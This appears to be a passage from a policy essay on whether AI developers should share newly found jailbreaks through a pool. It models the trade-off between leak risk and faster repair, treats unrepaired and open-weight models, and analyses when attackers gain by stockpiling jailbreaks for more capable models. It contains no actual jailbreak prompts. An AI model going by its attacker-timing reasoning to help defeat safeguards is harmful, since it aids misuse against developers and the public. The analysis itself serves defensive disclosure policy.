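Their argument applies better to a jailbreak's harmful output than to the jailbreak itself, because a developer can block most uses of the jailbreak centrally but can't recall a virus that someone has made using the model's instructions.

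Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that a disclosure most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the information but not skilled enough to discover it. A ready-made prompt extends the zone to people with very little skill, whereas a description of a new method would mostly help experts who had failed to find one.

### How much leak risk a pool can afford

Suppose a developer has found and fixed a jailbreak that also works on its rivals' models. Four quantities determine whether sharing it reduces the danger to those models:

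- a is the chance that attackers have the jailbreak anyway.
- L is the added chance that the pool leaks it before the rivals finish their repairs.
- D is the number of months the rivals' models stay exposed without sharing.
- d is the number of months they stay exposed with sharing.

Expected exposure is the chance that attackers have the jailbreak multiplied by the months in which it works. It is aD without sharing and (a + L)d with sharing. Pooling therefore lowers expected exposure when (a + L)d < aD, or

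L/a < D/d − 1.

These numbers are illustrative. If sharing cuts the exposure from six months to one, the right side is 5, so the leak risk added by the pool can be up to five times the chance that attackers already have the jailbreak. The table shows the largest tolerable leak risk for several repair times, with D fixed at six months.

| Exposure with sharing | If a is 10% | If a is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
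| 1 month | 50 percentage points | 2.5 points |
| 3 months | 10 points | 0.5 points |
| 6 months | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, sharing doesn't speed up the repair, so any added leak risk is a reason not to share. This could happen if the recipient already knew about the jailbreak or had nobody free to work on it.

Slow repairs weaken the case for pooling because they reduce exposure by less and give the jailbreaks more time to leak from the pool. At the invented rate used earlier, 2% per holder per year, five recipients would add a leak risk of about 0.8 percentage points over one month and 2.5 over three. If a is 0.5%, pooling passes the test if repairs take one month but not if they take three.

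The severity of the jailbreak and the number of vulnerable rivals don't appear in the inequality because doubling either one doubles both sides. Severity alone is therefore a poor reason to refuse to share. The better reason is that attackers are less likely to already have the most dangerous jailbreaks, so *a* is smaller for those.

The formula also assumes, for simplicity, that any attacker who gets the jailbreak has it from the first day. If attackers could instead find it at any moment in the six months, and the pool could leak it at any moment in the one month of repair, the tolerable leak risk would rise only slightly, from 5 to about 5.8 times a.

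### Which attackers already have it

The chance that attackers already have a jailbreak is hard to estimate, and it differs greatly between models. It is high for Grok 4.5, which simple public techniques can break, and much lower for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The chance also depends on the attacker's skill. Timm and colleagues found that, on Grok and Gemini, universal jailbreaks built with expert guidance were more likely than random ones to work in several areas of misuse.

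Shevlane and Dafoe advise considering the whole population of wrongdoers, not only the most capable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a skilled group already has the jailbreak and a 0.5% chance that a group of novices does. A pool cuts the repair time from six months to one, but the risk of a leak adds 3 percentage points to each group's chance of having the jailbreak. Expected exposure to the skilled group falls from 0.6 months to 0.13, while exposure to the novices rises from 0.03 months to 0.035. Whether the pool is worthwhile depends on how much harm each group could do, and for biological weapons the skilled group probably matters far more.

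Shevlane and Dafoe would also leave out of the estimate the chance that somebody else will soon publish the same result. Researchers sometimes use this chance to excuse a risky publication, but if everyone reasons this way, the excuse justifies everyone's publication. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. A developer that follows their advice wouldn't raise *a* on the grounds that another tester might post the jailbreak.

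The strongest objection to the inequality is that it treats a leak as no worse than one attacker's private discovery. A public leak can reach thousands of people. For software flaws, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack compared with limited disclosure. If a month of exposure after a leak does k times as much harm as a month in which attackers have only their own copy, the condition becomes

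kL/a < D/d − 1.

With k = 10, the tolerable leak risk in the six-to-one-month example falls to 5 percentage points if a is 10%, and to 0.25 points if a is 0.5%. In the second case, the 0.8 points of risk from the five recipients would now exceed the limit. So whether to pool a rare, well-hidden jailbreak can depend on how widely a leak would spread, which nobody can estimate well.

The inequality also leaves out the wish to beat competitors, which *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats as a motive separate from security.

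### Models that nobody repairs

Some flaws have no practical fix. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The researcher knew of no completely effective remedy short of giving up the master-key system.

Downloaded copies of open-weight models raise a similar problem, and so does a hosted model whose developer ignores warnings. Suppose such models stay worth attacking for 24 months, and a month of exposure on them does w times as much harm as a month on the models that developers will repair. Sharing can't shorten those 24 months, so a leak adds exposure there without any saving to offset it. The condition becomes

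L/a < (D − d)/(d + 24w).

| Harm on unrepaired models, relative to the others | Tolerable leak risk if a is 10% | Tolerable leak risk if a is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None (w = 0) | 50 points | 2.5 points |
| A tenth as much (w = 0.1) | About 15 points | About 0.7 points |
| As much (w = 1) | 2 points | 0.1 points |

If some models remain unrepaired, a leak can also do harm after every other developer has finished its repairs. If the recipients keep their copies for two years, the leak risk at the 2% rate is about 18 percentage points instead of 0.8. A leak near the end of the two years would do less harm, but there is still a strong reason to delete the pooled jailbreaks early if they work on unrepaired models.

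For open-weight models, w is probably small, since attackers who can strip out the trained refusals rarely need a secret prompt. According to the summary of Davies's talk, these models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, so a is high for them too. The tighter limits apply better to a capable hosted model whose developer doesn't act on reports. A pool should check whether such a model is vulnerable before distributing the prompt, even if that developer isn't a member.

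*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) takes a similar view of publishing test results. It recommends weighing how severe a weakness is, how well it transfers, whether anyone can patch it, and whether a release only documents the weakness or makes it much easier to exploit. By default, it recommends publishing totals, broad types of attack and cleaned-up examples.

### Attackers who save jailbreaks for stronger models

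The exposure model assumes that attackers use a jailbreak as soon as they have it. An attacker might instead save it for a more capable AI model. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, calculates when waiting would benefit the attacker.

In the essay's model, a saved jailbreak has a half-life of h months. After h months, there is a 50% chance that it has stopped working, perhaps because somebody else reported it or a new model resists it. Meanwhile, models' capabilities double every t months, and each doubling adds one unit to what the attacker can gain. A jailbreak worth 1 today would be worth 2 after one doubling and 3 after two, if it still worked. An attacker who waits m months can therefore expect

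2^(−m/h) × (1 + m/t).

Waiting pays for as long as the potential gain grows faster, in percentage terms, than the chance of survival shrinks. The gain grows at a rate of 1/(t + m) per month, and the chance shrinks at a rate of ln 2/h. Setting these equal gives the best wait:

m = h/ln 2 − t,

or no wait if the result is negative. The table uses the essay's doubling time of 4.3 months.

| Half-life | Best wait | Chance that the jailbreak still works | Expected value, compared with using it now |
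|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | The same |

Pooling would probably shorten the half-life of jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that one company discovered would soon stop working on the others' models. If the half-life fell from twelve months to three, an attacker would have almost no reason to wait, and the jailbreak's expected value would fall by nearly half. Developers might then see more attacks just after the pool opened, as attackers used the jailbreaks they had saved, and could easily mistake the increase for a leak.

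Months of exposure also count differently when an attacker saves a jailbreak, because the harm comes only later, if a more capable model has the same weakness. A repair is therefore worth more than the five months it saves in the example if it carries over to future models, and less if it disappears at the next training run.

### Whether pooling makes attackers less patient

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014), a forerunner of the essay's model, studies when a government should use a secret way into a rival's computers. It separates two chances that the essay combines. Persistence is the chance that the method still works next year if nobody uses it, and stealth is the chance that it still works if somebody does. High persistence makes it worthwhile to wait for an important occasion, while high stealth makes it worthwhile to act now because the government can probably use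 the method again.

Pooling could lower both stealth, which would give an attacker more reason to wait, and persistence, which would give them less. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. If persistence and stealth are both 80%, the attacker should act whatever the stakes. If stealth falls to 40%, perhaps because a company that catches the attack warns all the others, the attacker should wait for stakes of at least 3. If persistence then falls to 40% as well, and stealth falls further to 20%, the attacker should again act whatever the stakes.

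A pool that shares only the attacks its members catch could make attackers more patient, while one that also shares testers' discoveries is more likely to make them hurry. In both cases an attack method becomes less valuable to the attacker. Its value falls from 12.5 to 5.8 when only stealth drops, and to 4.3 when persistence drops as well.

Axelrod and Iliev add that an attacker whose stakes never change, such as a criminal who steals credit card details, should use a method immediately and for as long as it works. The July essay implies more patience because it assumes that better models keep raising the stakes. That assumption is plausible for cyberattacks, but someone who wants sexual images of celebrities would gain little from a model twice as capable.

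### How far to trust the waiting times

The doubling time comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of tasks that an agent completes half the time, based on how long they take a human. The estimate depends on the tasks and years chosen. METR (2026) gives about seven months for 2019 to 2025 on its original tasks, but only 89 days for the period since 2024 on a newer set. With a half-life of twelve months, using these figures changes the best wait to about 10 or 14 months, which hardly affects the argument. With a half-life of three months, the shorter doubling time increases the best wait from about a day to six weeks.

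*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in human completion times changed the doubling times by less than 10%. The doubling times are a less certain guide to misuse, because METR's tasks mainly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects the results to vary greatly in other fields, so a doubling time for biological misuse could be quite different. The measurements are also becoming less reliable for the longest time horizons. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

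How the attacker's gain grows matters more. The essay assumes that each doubling of capability adds the same amount to the gain, but acknowledges that the gain could grow faster or slower than this. If the gain itself doubled every 4.3 months, an attacker with a half-life longer than 4.3 months should wait indefinitely, and one with a shorter half-life should act at once. If the gain levelled off, attackers would have less reason to wait than the table suggests.

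The half-life of a good private jailbreak is unknown. The essay cites a median life of about five years for secret software flaws. With that half-life, the formula gives a wait of nearly seven years, which is hard to believe when developers replace their models several times a year. The author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence. The essay also assumes that developers respond to new attacks by strengthening their safeguards, which the author admits may be false for some models.

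Pool members could replace some of this guesswork by testing each newly reported jailbreak on older versions of their models to see how long it would have worked before anyone reported it. The results would probably understate the half-life, because the longest-lasting jailbreaks are the ones nobody has reported yet.
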